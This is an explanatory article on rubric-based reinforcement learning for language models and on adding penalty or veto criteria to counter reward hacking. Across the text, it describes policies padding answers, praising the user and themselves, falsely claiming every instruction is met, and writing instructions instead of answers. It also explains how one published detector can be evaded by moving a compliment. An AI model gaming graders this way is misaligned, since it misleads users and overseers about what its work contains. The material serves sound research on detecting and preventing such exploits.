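# Adding exploit-detecting criteria and penalty items to rubrics during training

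## How rubric rewards work and where a penalty enters the score

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can grade an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests. Most requests can't be graded this way. For example, an accurate reply to a patient's question can still be incomplete, or so long that the patient misses the warning in it.

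Developers increasingly use rubrics for requests of this kind. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for an answer, each of which a grader can check separately. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement and say that rubrics for language models began as a way to evaluate outputs and only later became a training signal. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

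A second language model usually does the grading, and the model in training learns from whatever the grader credits. Some of the behaviours it learns raise the score without improving the answer. These are called exploits, and the general problem is called reward hacking. Developers who spot an exploit often patch the rubric by adding a criterion that detects the behaviour and carries a penalty. How well this works depends a good deal on where the penalty enters the score.

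### The training loop

The training loop has four parts: a prompt, a rubric for that prompt, a policy (the language model in training) and a judge (the model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version, built at the data company Scale AI. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers, called rollouts, to each prompt, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer against the rubric. An update shifted the policy towards the better-scoring answers, and the updated policy answered the next batch of prompts.

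In this set-up, the rubric stays fixed while the policy is trained. The rubric's writer can only plan for the answers they expect, and after a few hundred updates the policy may produce kinds of answers that nobody expected.

### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion carries a weight that reflects its importance. *RAR^2* (2026), a paper from Tencent's Hunyuan team, writes the score in a form that leaves room for penalties:

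$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A penalty item is a criterion with a negative weight. It lowers the numerator when the unwanted behaviour is present but is left out of the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1. Dividing by the total positive weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or total weight.

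An invented case shows the arithmetic. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and the rubric reads:

- 4 points: warns that ibuprofen combined with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding
- 3 points: discusses the risk factors that apply to this patient
- 2 points: names a safer painkiller
- 1 point: mentions follow-up
- minus 2 points: pads the answer with generic material

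A concise answer gives the warning and names paracetamol. It earns 4 points for the first and 2 for the second, out of a possible 10, so it scores 0.6. A padded answer makes the same two points, then lists every known risk factor for bleeding and closes with stock advice to see a doctor if anything changes. The judge credits all four positive items, for 10 points, and takes off 2 for the padding. The padded answer scores 0.8, which is higher than the concise answer's score despite the penalty.

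The penalty item worked correctly here. The judge detected the padding and deducted 2 points, but the padding had earned 4. A penalty of 4 would produce a tie, and only a larger one would put the concise answer ahead. The penalty needed also varies from prompt to prompt, because it depends on how many points padding can earn. A developer who adds one standard penalty to thousands of rubrics has no easy way of knowing that number for each prompt.

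Published systems handle penalties differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their "pitfall" items positively (the answer avoids misinformation, for example), so an answer earns credit for avoiding the fault. Each of these items has a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative items but gives credit when the fault is absent, and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. Either convention gives the concise answer 8/12, about 0.67, and the padded one 10/12, about 0.83. Neither changes the ranking, because each only adds the same constant to every answer's score and then divides by a different total.

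A rubric can also be scored without a formula. Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single grade from 1 to 10, which produced the strongest overall results in their tests. With this method, developers don't have to tune weights, but the judge determines how much a penalty lowers the grade.

### Why only the comparison within a group counts

Scores do not act on the policy directly. The most common algorithm among the methods tabulated by Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in the original work), and each answer $i$ with score $r_i$ receives an advantage:

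$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, while answers below the average become less likely. The same advantage applies to every token of an answer, so if a padded answer scores above average, the update reinforces its padding along with its warning.

With only the two warfarin answers in the group, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the concise answer gets an advantage of −1 and the padded one gets +1. If the developer raises the padding penalty from 2 to 3, the padded answer drops to 0.7. That is still above the concise answer's 0.6, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. In a group of two, a penalty that leaves the order unchanged does not change the advantages. In a larger group it can, because the relative distances between scores also matter.

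If all the answers in a group get the same score, none is above or below the average, so the prompt provides no training signal. *DAPO* (2025) reports that prompts on which every answer was correct became steadily more common during training. It addresses this by sampling extra prompts and discarding the uninformative ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls equal-score groups "silent groups" and says they occur mostly on very easy and very hard prompts.

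Rubrics also produce silent groups, sometimes even when the answers are not good. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups after 600 training steps. During training, the policy's answers had increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation required by the prompt.

A penalty added late in training may have no effect at first, because every answer may already contain the exploit. If all 16 answers to a prompt contain padding, a 0.2 deduction lowers every score and the average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. The penalty starts to work only once the policy happens to write an answer without the exploit, which is a reason to catch exploits while they are still rare.

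### Two sources of exploits

An answer can get undeserved points in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, so that even a faultless judge would give a poor answer a high score.

Both occur in the warfarin case. The judge wrongly gave the padded answer 3 points for discussing this patient, when it only listed everything that can cause bleeding. The judge was right to award the point for follow-up, since stock advice to see a doctor does mention follow-up, but that criterion required too little. Before the penalty item was added, nothing in the rubric counted against padding, so the padded answer would have scored a full 1.0.

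Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two sources by experiment. To measure the judge's errors, they gave the same answers and the same rubrics to a panel of three stronger models, which served as reference judges and had no part in training. They then looked at the criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, and counted how many of them all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical prompts, the share rose from 39% to 65% in the course of training. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

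- the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts
- it treated something unstated as though the answer had stated it
- it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim

The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric-free judges, which rate whole answers without seeing the rubric, to find what the rubrics left out. Even after training with the stronger judge, the rubric-free judges preferred the model from before training, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained one. The gains were mostly in completeness and in presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. The rubrics had only positive weights, so they contained no penalty items that might have discouraged these declines. Mahmoud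 and colleagues acknowledge that the link between presence-based criteria and the decline is a correlation, but it is consistent with the incentive to add content. An absence-based criterion, which an answer meets by avoiding something, would be the natural way to offset that incentive.

The fix depends on the source of the error. A better judge reduces the first kind of error but not the omissions. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides omissions into flawed criteria and incomplete coverage. In one of its examples, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric checked only whether the output was "a script", and the policy returned Python code. More precise wording would have fixed that ambiguous criterion. In another, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols, and the rubric needed a new item because no criterion covered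 language.

### Three ways to apply an exploit-detecting criterion

An exploit-detecting criterion is one that someone has written to recognise a particular exploit. It can enter the score in three ways.

A **deduction** subtracts a fixed amount when the judge finds the exploit, as in the warfarin rubric. Points from other criteria can offset the deduction. Li and colleagues also saw this in training.

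An **extra required item** is used with an all-or-nothing score, which gives 1 to an answer that meets every criterion and 0 to any other. For example, if "The answer contains no padding" is added to the criteria, any answer with padding scores 0. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used this scheme at Meta to train a model to follow complex instructions.

A **veto** sets the whole score to zero if the judge finds the exploit and otherwise leaves the ordinary score unchanged. Li and colleagues multiply the ordinary score by the verdict on each anti-exploit item, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so failing any one item makes the whole score zero.

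The table shows each rule applied to the two warfarin answers and to a third answer that meets all four positive criteria without padding, which the policy might occasionally write.

| How the padding criterion enters | Concise answer | Padded answer | Complete answer, no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deduction of 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Required item, all-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
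| Veto | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

When a group contains only the concise and the padded answer, the deduction reinforces the padded one and the veto reinforces the concise one. The all-or-nothing score gives both answers 0, because the concise one misses two positive items and the padded one fails the new requirement, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Adding the third answer raises the average under the deduction to 0.8, which is the padded answer's own score, so the update neither strengthens nor weakens that answer. The all-or-nothing score now reinforces the third answer and pushes the other two down equally. How well a rule works therefore depends partly on what the policy can already write.

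He and colleagues found that the strict score worked better in their setting. Their model averaged 58.1 on their benchmark after all-or-nothing training, against 53.6 when each answer received the fraction of criteria it met. The benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours training on the same rule. Training on an equal mixture of the two scores gave a result in between. On the warfarin rubric, that mixture would again score the padded answer higher, at 0.4 against 0.3 for the concise one. For medical questions, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues against collapsing partial credit into a binary result, because GRPO needs scores that differ whenever the answers differ in quality.

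The veto avoids both the offsetting and the loss of partial credit, but it makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If the judge wrongly flags a concise answer for padding, the answer loses 0.2 under the deduction and its entire score under the veto. Such mistakes are not rare. When *RAR^2* had the same judge apply the same criterion several times, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Li and colleagues reduced the risk by showing the judge a sound answer from a stronger model alongside the suspect one. Human reviewers then agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits, up from 67.1% without the comparison.

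A veto can also cancel only part of the score. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators partly on a model of human preferences. They found two exploits, which were unrequested garbled text and photographic realism where the prompt specified another style. Their veto removes only the positive preference reward from an image with either fault. It applies only when the fault conflicts with the prompt, because realism is appropriate when the prompt asks for a photograph. Without that condition, the trained model's win rate against the original model fell from 63.5% to 55.9%.

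### Two questions for the documented cases

The arithmetic shows how a penalty changes the scores of answers the judge has already classified, but not how the policy responds over thousands of updates. That leaves two questions to examine in the documented cases.

One question is whether patching the rubric can keep up with the exploits a policy learns. Li and colleagues trained a policy on fixed rubrics and tracked how often its answers beat those of GPT-4.1. This win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general anti-exploit criteria to every rubric delayed the decline until about step 220 of 300 but did not prevent it.

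The other question is whether penalties create new exploits. Ban and colleagues chose a veto partly because a separate reward for passing the detectors would give the policy another target to exploit. In their comparison, the veto version won 63.5% of the time and the version with the added reward won 52.6%, but a version with no detectors won 64.2%, and each figure comes from a single training run. A veto also gives the policy more to gain from disguising padding. In the warfarin case, a padded response scores 0.2 higher under the deduction if the judge misses the padding than if the judge catches it, and under the veto the difference is 1.0. The policy can also avoid the penalty by cutting useful detail along with the filler, and the score will not drop if no rubric item covers that detail.

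## Reading the highest-scoring answers: Ant Group's veto on praise and self-praise

A developer can only write a padding criterion after noticing that the policy pads its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, found such habits by reading the answers that had earned suspiciously high scores. The policy repeatedly complimented the user on the question and itself on the answer. The team wrote a detector for both kinds of praise and gave a score of zero to any answer that contained either.

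### From reward spikes to a defence rubric

The project, called Rubicon, trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 prompts, using more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. The early training stages focused on following instructions exactly, and the later ones on creative, social and emotional tasks.

Some of these rubrics ask for broad judgements. One that the team published, for creative and empathetic writing, asks the judge to rate how well an answer connects with the user, how insightful it is and how well it is composed. Under such a rubric, the judge could score a compliment as warmth and an answer's remark about its own clear structure as good structure. Huang and colleagues did not test why their judge rewarded either habit, so this is only a plausible explanation.

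In the early stages, when training covered only a few capabilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. This caused what the team calls "catastrophic reward spikes", after which further training achieved little. The team selected the saved rollouts with abnormally high rewards from these runs, sorted the recurring exploits into categories, and used them to write a "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric", which it applied in every later stage. Huang and colleagues do not report how many answers they read or what score counted as abnormal, so another team could follow the general procedure but not reproduce it exactly.

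### How the detector works

Huang and colleagues call their detector a "deterministic heuristic filter". What they publish is a prompt for a language model, which need not give the same verdict every time. The model receives the answer alone, without the user's question, and works through four steps:

1. It reads the whole text and separates the main answer from any added remarks.
2. It isolates the first sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.
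3. It checks that sentence for opening praise. The sentence has to be about the user's question and has to praise or affirm it, with a word such as "good", "great" or "interesting".
4. It scans the full text for favourable remarks about the answer itself. These can take three forms: a phrase such as "this response is" or "the above article is" followed by a word of praise (pattern A), a note beginning with "Note:", "Attention:" or an asterisk that vouches for the answer's completeness, structure or sources (pattern B), or a bold label that introduces such a claim (pattern C).

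The model then fills in four fields: a true-or-false verdict for each habit and a copy of the offending text.

The labels in the prompt's worked examples are easy to misread. "PASS" means that the answer contains praise or self-praise, so an answer labeled PASS gets a zero. For praise, "This is a great question" is a PASS, while "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" is a FAIL because it praises the subject and not the question. For self-praise, "(This is a high-quality response...)" is a PASS and "Physics is an objective science" is a FAIL.

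A single match of either kind triggers the veto, so even a sound answer that opens with "Great question!" scores zero.

### Four invented answers

The answers in this table are invented, and the verdicts come from applying the published steps by hand. A language model running the prompt could produce different verdicts.

| What the user wants | What the answer contains | Verdict under the written steps |
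|---|---|---|
| Advice on ibuprofen and warfarin | "Hello! What a great question." | No match, score unchanged |
| The same advice | "I have covered every risk you need to know about." | No match, score unchanged |
| The same advice, with its source | "Note: the advice above follows the current national guideline." | Pattern B, score 0 |
| An opinion on a letter the model wrote earlier | "This document is clear and well organised, but the second paragraph is too long." | Pattern A, score 0 |

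The greeting gets past the detector because "Hello!" counts as the first sentence. A heading would work too, since a line break also ends the sentence. A policy under training can therefore evade the detector just by moving the compliment.

The outcome for the second answer depends on how literally the model interprets its instructions. The answer fits none of the three patterns, but the prompt also describes its target more generally, as "evaluating one's own response". One of the published PASS examples begins "The following content is", which is not a listed phrase either, so the team evidently expected some flexibility. Wording that pattern A doesn't strictly cover also appears in real training. In *OPD Before RL*, the judge gave full marks to an answer that described a derivation without supplying it and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria."

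The last two answers are false alarms, which are harder to fix by adding phrases to the list. A user who asks for a source should get one, and a user who asks whether a letter is ready to send should get an honest opinion. The detector isn't given the request, so it can't distinguish an opinion the user wanted from unprompted self-praise. The same would happen to feedback on an essay the user wrote. If the policy writes several reviews of a good letter, the ones that call it good score zero, while the ones that only find fault keep their scores. Training on such prompts would push the policy towards harsher reviews than the letters deserve.

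The grading prompt in *OPD Before RL* avoids most of this. The judge sees the conversation and has instructions not to penalise discussion of evaluation when the user asks for it. If an answer makes an empty claim of quality, the judge withdraws credit only from the criteria that rest on the claim, under the rule that "a self-certifying sentence must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere". The drawback is that self-praise in an otherwise sound answer loses no credit, so training with this prompt would do less to discourage it. The researchers used the prompt to regrade answers, not as a training reward, so its effect on a policy is unknown. He et al. at Meta did train against self-evaluation, by adding a criterion to every rubric.

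### What the veto can take credit for

Huang and colleagues say the defence rubric prevented the spikes, which made training markedly more stable and allowed longer runs. They publish no reward curves to support this, no count of the answers the veto caught, and no results from a run without it.

The finished model averaged 70.50 over seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, up 5.21 points from the original model's 65.29 before any of this training. The largest gain was 13 points on Judgemark, while the score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell by 1.85. The average gain reflects the combined effect of the rubrics, the choice of prompts, the staged schedule and the veto, and the figures don't show how much of it, if any, came from the veto.

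Even the claim about stability has other possible explanations. The later stages added the veto, but they also used different tasks and rubrics. The team also filtered its data before and between stages, dropping prompts on which the base model scored very high or very low, and some of those prompts may have had the easiest rubrics to exploit. The team's account is still believable, since giving an answer zero for opening with a compliment should strongly discourage such openings, but it remains the team's impression of its own runs.

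Li and colleagues tested the veto as a scoring rule by training the same 7-billion-parameter model three ways: without anti-exploit criteria, with such criteria averaged into the score, and with the criteria as vetoes. The models scored 81.2, 80.8 and 82.9, respectively, on the instruction-following benchmark InfoBench, and 2.0, 3.4 and 5.3 on Arena-Hard-2.0, a set of difficult user requests. The veto did best on both, and on InfoBench averaging the criteria was no better than leaving them out. However, a judge wrote these criteria for individual prompts during training, with a good reference answer to compare against, so the result supports vetoes in general more than it supports a fixed list of phrases.

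### Why errors at the top matter most

The Ant Group team started from the highest scores because the spikes were there. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a second, mathematical reason to look there when training against an imperfect score.

Their analysis starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the policy seeks a high score but pays a price for drifting away from the model it started as. The best policy under this trade-off has a known form:

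$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor for an answer that scores 0.9 is about 3,000 times the factor for one that scores 0.1.

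Zhang and colleagues then ask what happens when the score ranks answers wrongly. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the imperfect score has the same even spread but gives some of the values to the wrong answers. The policy then drifts equally far whatever the errors are, which makes different kinds of error comparable. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that score $u$, the average true quality after training is:

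$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

This is a weighted average in which high-scoring answers carry almost all the weight. With $\beta$ again at 0.1, a score that ranks every answer correctly gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the order of the better half of the answers lowers the average to 0.60, while reversing the worse half lowers it by only 0.002. A reward can therefore train a good policy even if it is very poor at separating bad answers from mediocre ones, provided that it ranks the top answers correctly.

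The assumptions simplify real training. They tie each level of quality to a single score, whereas self-praise gives two equally good answers different scores. GRPO also makes a limited number of updates and does not reach the ideal policy exactly. But the exponential factor does not depend on either assumption about the scores, and it favours high-scoring answers whatever the reason for their scores. A developer who has time to read only a few dozen answers therefore has good reason to choose the highest-scoring ones.

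### Refining a rubric by comparing excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues based a practical method on the theory. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two answers to the prompt and revised the rubric to reflect what distinguished them. In the repeated version, the two answers in a pool that scored highest under the current rubric became the next pair to compare. The answers came from models stronger than the policy, because the policy rarely writes excellent ones.

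One of their medical examples concerns a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers both diagnosed a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, called it an emergency and recommended intravenous antibiotics. Both scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. The revised rubric added one item for saying that the diagnosis needs urgent imaging, which only one answer had mentioned, and another for noting which other nerves the clot might affect. With these items, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

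To test whether such revisions help, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from 16 leading models.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | HealthBench score |
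|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Better pairs produced better rubrics in all three fields. GPT-4.1 deliberately filled both roles, writing the rubrics and judging the win rates, to keep disagreements between two models out of the comparison. Part of the gain could therefore be a closer fit to GPT-4.1's own preferences. The HealthBench scores ease this concern somewhat because they rest on criteria from medical experts.

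The team also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. For pairs of strong answers, agreement rose from 40.3% with the original rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs. Ties counted as errors, so scores below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing, but they still failed to pick GPT-4.1's preferred answer about half the time. The diverse pairs reached 47.9% but trained the better policy, so accuracy on strong answers, at least as measured here, does not fully explain the difference in policy quality.

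In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics revised with a single pair peaked early and then got worse quickly. Policies trained on rubrics revised several times with diverse answers also got worse eventually, but much later.

The kind of revision may be part of the reason. Only 6.6% of the changes that the team catalogued for health introduced penalties or prohibitions. The largest category, at 16.7%, required the answer to state or justify something explicitly. Such criteria are presence-based and have the drawbacks that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. The compared answers also came from models that had never trained against these rubrics, so the comparisons could show what made one answer better than another but not what the policy would later do to raise its score. Li and colleagues similarly object that rubrics refined before training go out of date as the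 policy's answers change. Their method compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer at every training step, which made each step 41% slower.

### When the exploit has become normal

Looking for abnormally high scores is a way to find an exploit only while the exploit is rare, because high scores become normal once most answers contain it.

In the *OPD Before RL* run where whole groups of answers earned full marks, a keyword search after 600 steps flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own quality. The average score was 0.830, but it fell to 0.404 when the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. A search for outliers would have found nothing in the tied groups, but a person could still have seen that required content was missing by reading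 a few of the flagged answers against their questions. By this stage, a random sample would have worked as well as the highest-scoring answers.

Comparing an answer with others also becomes less useful as an exploit spreads. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave language models 517 transcripts of coding work, about half of them honest, and asked which ones cheated. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it saw transcripts in groups and 45% when it saw them one at a time. Detection improved as the share of honest transcripts in a group rose. A spreading exploit reduces that share in a policy's own rollouts, which weakens the contrast. A reference answer from another model can restore it, as Li and colleagues found when they checked their judge's decisions.

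A defence rubric based on early runs can also miss exploits that arise later. In another *OPD Before RL* run, the policy stopped answering questions and wrote instructions for answering them. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it produced bullet points telling the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave the answer 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, though the search can also catch legitimate how-to advice. The published excerpt contains no compliment to the user and no self-praise, so it would not trigger Ant Group's veto. Someone has to keep reading answers as training goes on. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried giving this job to an AI agent that searches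 the training logs.

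## Two criteria in every rubric: Meta's answer to false claims of compliance

Ant Group's veto dealt with praise. A claim that the answer meets every requirement can do more damage, because the judge's job is to decide whether it does. Early in their work on instruction following at Meta, He and colleagues found that their policy, Llama 4 Maverick, began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and that the judge gave undeserved credit to answers that contained them.

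Their method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), trains on prompts written by people at the data vendor Surge. A fine-tuned model writes a separate rubric for each prompt. To stop the false claims, the team added the same two criteria to every rubric. The first is whether the policy gave "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second is whether the answer is complete, with no cut-off in the last sentence.

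The first criterion is much broader than Ant Group's patterns, so a policy can't get round it just by rephrasing or moving a remark. The judge also sees the conversation, so it can tell when a user has asked for a self-assessment. But it has to decide what counts as weird or very verbose, and a short false claim might pass. The paper doesn't explain the second criterion, but its examples suggest it was added because the policy sometimes assessed and rewrote its answer over and over until the text broke off.

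### Why each criterion works as a veto

RIFL uses the all-or-nothing score. If $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are the verdicts on the ordinary criteria (1 for met, 0 for not met) and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the verdicts on the two added ones, the reward is

$$R = a_1 a_2 \prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i$$

A zero for either added criterion makes the whole product zero, whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose a rubric has eight ordinary criteria plus the two added ones, and an honest answer meets five of the eight. Another answer also meets five but claims to meet all eight, and the judge believes it. If the score were the fraction of criteria judged to be met, the honest answer would get 7/10 and the false one 9/10, since it fails only the criterion on self-evaluation. Under RIFL's rule both get 0, so the false claim brings no advantage, but the honest answer gets no credit for the five criteria it met.

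As with any veto, a false claim that the judge misses increases the reward more than it would under fractional scoring. Here the reward would rise from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.7 to 1.

In He and colleagues' tests, the strict score led overall but trailed fractional scoring in multi-turn conversations, 56.4 to 64.4. The published average for the half-and-half mixture of the two is 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8, which would put the mixture slightly below fractional scoring.

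### A better judge at the same time

The added criteria depend on a judge to enforce them, and the team also replaced its judge. The original judge was an ordinary copy of Llama 4 Maverick, and its agreement with human experts had an F1 score of only 0.515 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). Annotators checked answers against one criterion at a time, recording a verdict and a reason. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts with these records raised the F1 to 0.656. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, with a reward for matching the human verdicts, raised it to 0.728, close to the 0.723 of OpenAI's o3-mini.

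That still leaves many errors, and a single one can change an all-or-nothing score. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of the criteria that answers met, and its errors were independent, an answer that met all ten criteria in a rubric would be rewarded only 60% of the time.

He and colleagues say the two criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments", but they don't report how often the policy made false claims with and without the criteria. The full method raised the average on their benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, but that gain reflects the combined effect of the new judge, the added criteria and the rest of the training. For each of the two fixes, they published only a single pair of answers as evidence.

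In the pair of responses for the judge, the task is to write an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with at most five exclamation marks. The policy trained against the original judge wrote a draft with 14, added a note giving the count as five, and then began four rewrites, the last of which is unfinished. The policy trained against the fine-tuned judge wrote a single invitation with ten exclamation marks, which also breaks the limit, but it did not claim to have kept to it.

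The two responses that illustrate the criteria are to a teacher who wants up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the two criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met. It then wrote that about half the jokes involved fruit or vegetables, when four of the five did, before revising one joke and reprinting the set. The policy trained with the criteria wrote only five jokes, but all five involve fruit or vegetables.

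In both pairs, the self-assessment disappeared but a failure to follow instructions remained. The cleaner answers are easier to use and no longer mislead the reader about what they contain. But one example of each fix isn't enough to tell how often it works. If the joke comparison used the fine-tuned judge, which the paper doesn't specify, a better judge alone was not enough to stop the false claims of compliance.

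### Earlier items added to every prompt

Standing instructions against known exploits predate RIFL. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that takes a few written principles along with the answer and outputs a single score. Their policy learned three ways to exploit it: giving high-level advice in place of a solution, praising itself, and adding unrequested lessons, such as further examples after a solved mathematics problem. The team wrote one principle against each habit. They could keep the same reward model because it had been trained with negated principles and so had learned to apply prohibitions. Sun and colleagues call the result "markedly effective". These principles have no fixed weight, so the reward model determines how much a violation lowers the score.

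In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite that work as a precedent. In their first experiments, models trained on checklists sometimes produced an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The team suspected reward hacking and added a "universal requirement" to every checklist. This requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to have a tone that suits the context.

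The universal requirement has the maximum weight of 100, but the score is a weighted average, so a response that fails it can still earn points from the other items. How much it loses depends on the weights of those items. One published checklist, for a question about dyspraxia and fire-service command, has five items with a total weight of 420. Adding the universal requirement brings the total to 520, so a response that fails it completely loses 19% of the possible score. For a translation request with two other items of weight 100 each, the loss is a third. The requirement also combines two questions, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it.

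Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from the starting model, scored both and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one, rather than training against the score in a continuous loop. The universal requirement could therefore only affect which of the two answers the model was trained to prefer. Their main comparisons all include the requirement, so they don't show how much it helped.

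### False claims in science answers

The exploit reappeared in work that some of the same Meta researchers published almost a year later. The judge in the *OPD Before RL* run described earlier, Qwen3-32B, was instructed to give a true-or-false verdict on each criterion with no explanation, so it never had to identify the part of the answer that earned the credit.

The policy's training before reinforcement learning seems to have mattered. It had learned to imitate answers from a larger model that saw the rubric and had been told to maximise the score. Those answers may already have contained claims of compliance, which the judge then rewarded. A second policy had written its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with the same judge, the keyword search that flagged three quarters of the first policy's answers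 flagged only 1.7% of the second's.

The researchers regraded 3,082 of the first policy's 4,096 answers. The judge first followed new instructions to quote supporting text. The researchers then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing or contained only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Stage | Mean score, all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original verdicts | 0.830 |
| After regrading with the new instructions | 0.422 |
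| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The new instructions accounted for nearly all of the fall. Since the unflagged answers kept their scores, the flagged ones lost about 0.57 on average. The original judge could evidently detect much of the missing content once its instructions included checking for it.

Part of the fall could reflect a harsher judge, because the table doesn't show how ordinary answers would score under the new instructions. The final evaluation gives some reassurance, since GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under a similar requirement for evidence and the best model still scored 0.829 on the science questions.

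In GPT-4o-mini's more elaborate version, the judge receives the answer with numbered lines and gives two verdicts on each criterion, one as an ordinary grader and one after discounting shortcuts. A script checks that each of the judge's quotations exactly matches the line it cites. The judge may withdraw credit only if it is highly confident that the answer substitutes claims or other surface features for the requested content. It must still apply penalty items, even when the fault looks like an attempt to game the score. The judge may assess properties that have no line to quote, such as concision, from the answer as a whole. A false claim could still influence those verdicts.

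### New instructions or a new criterion

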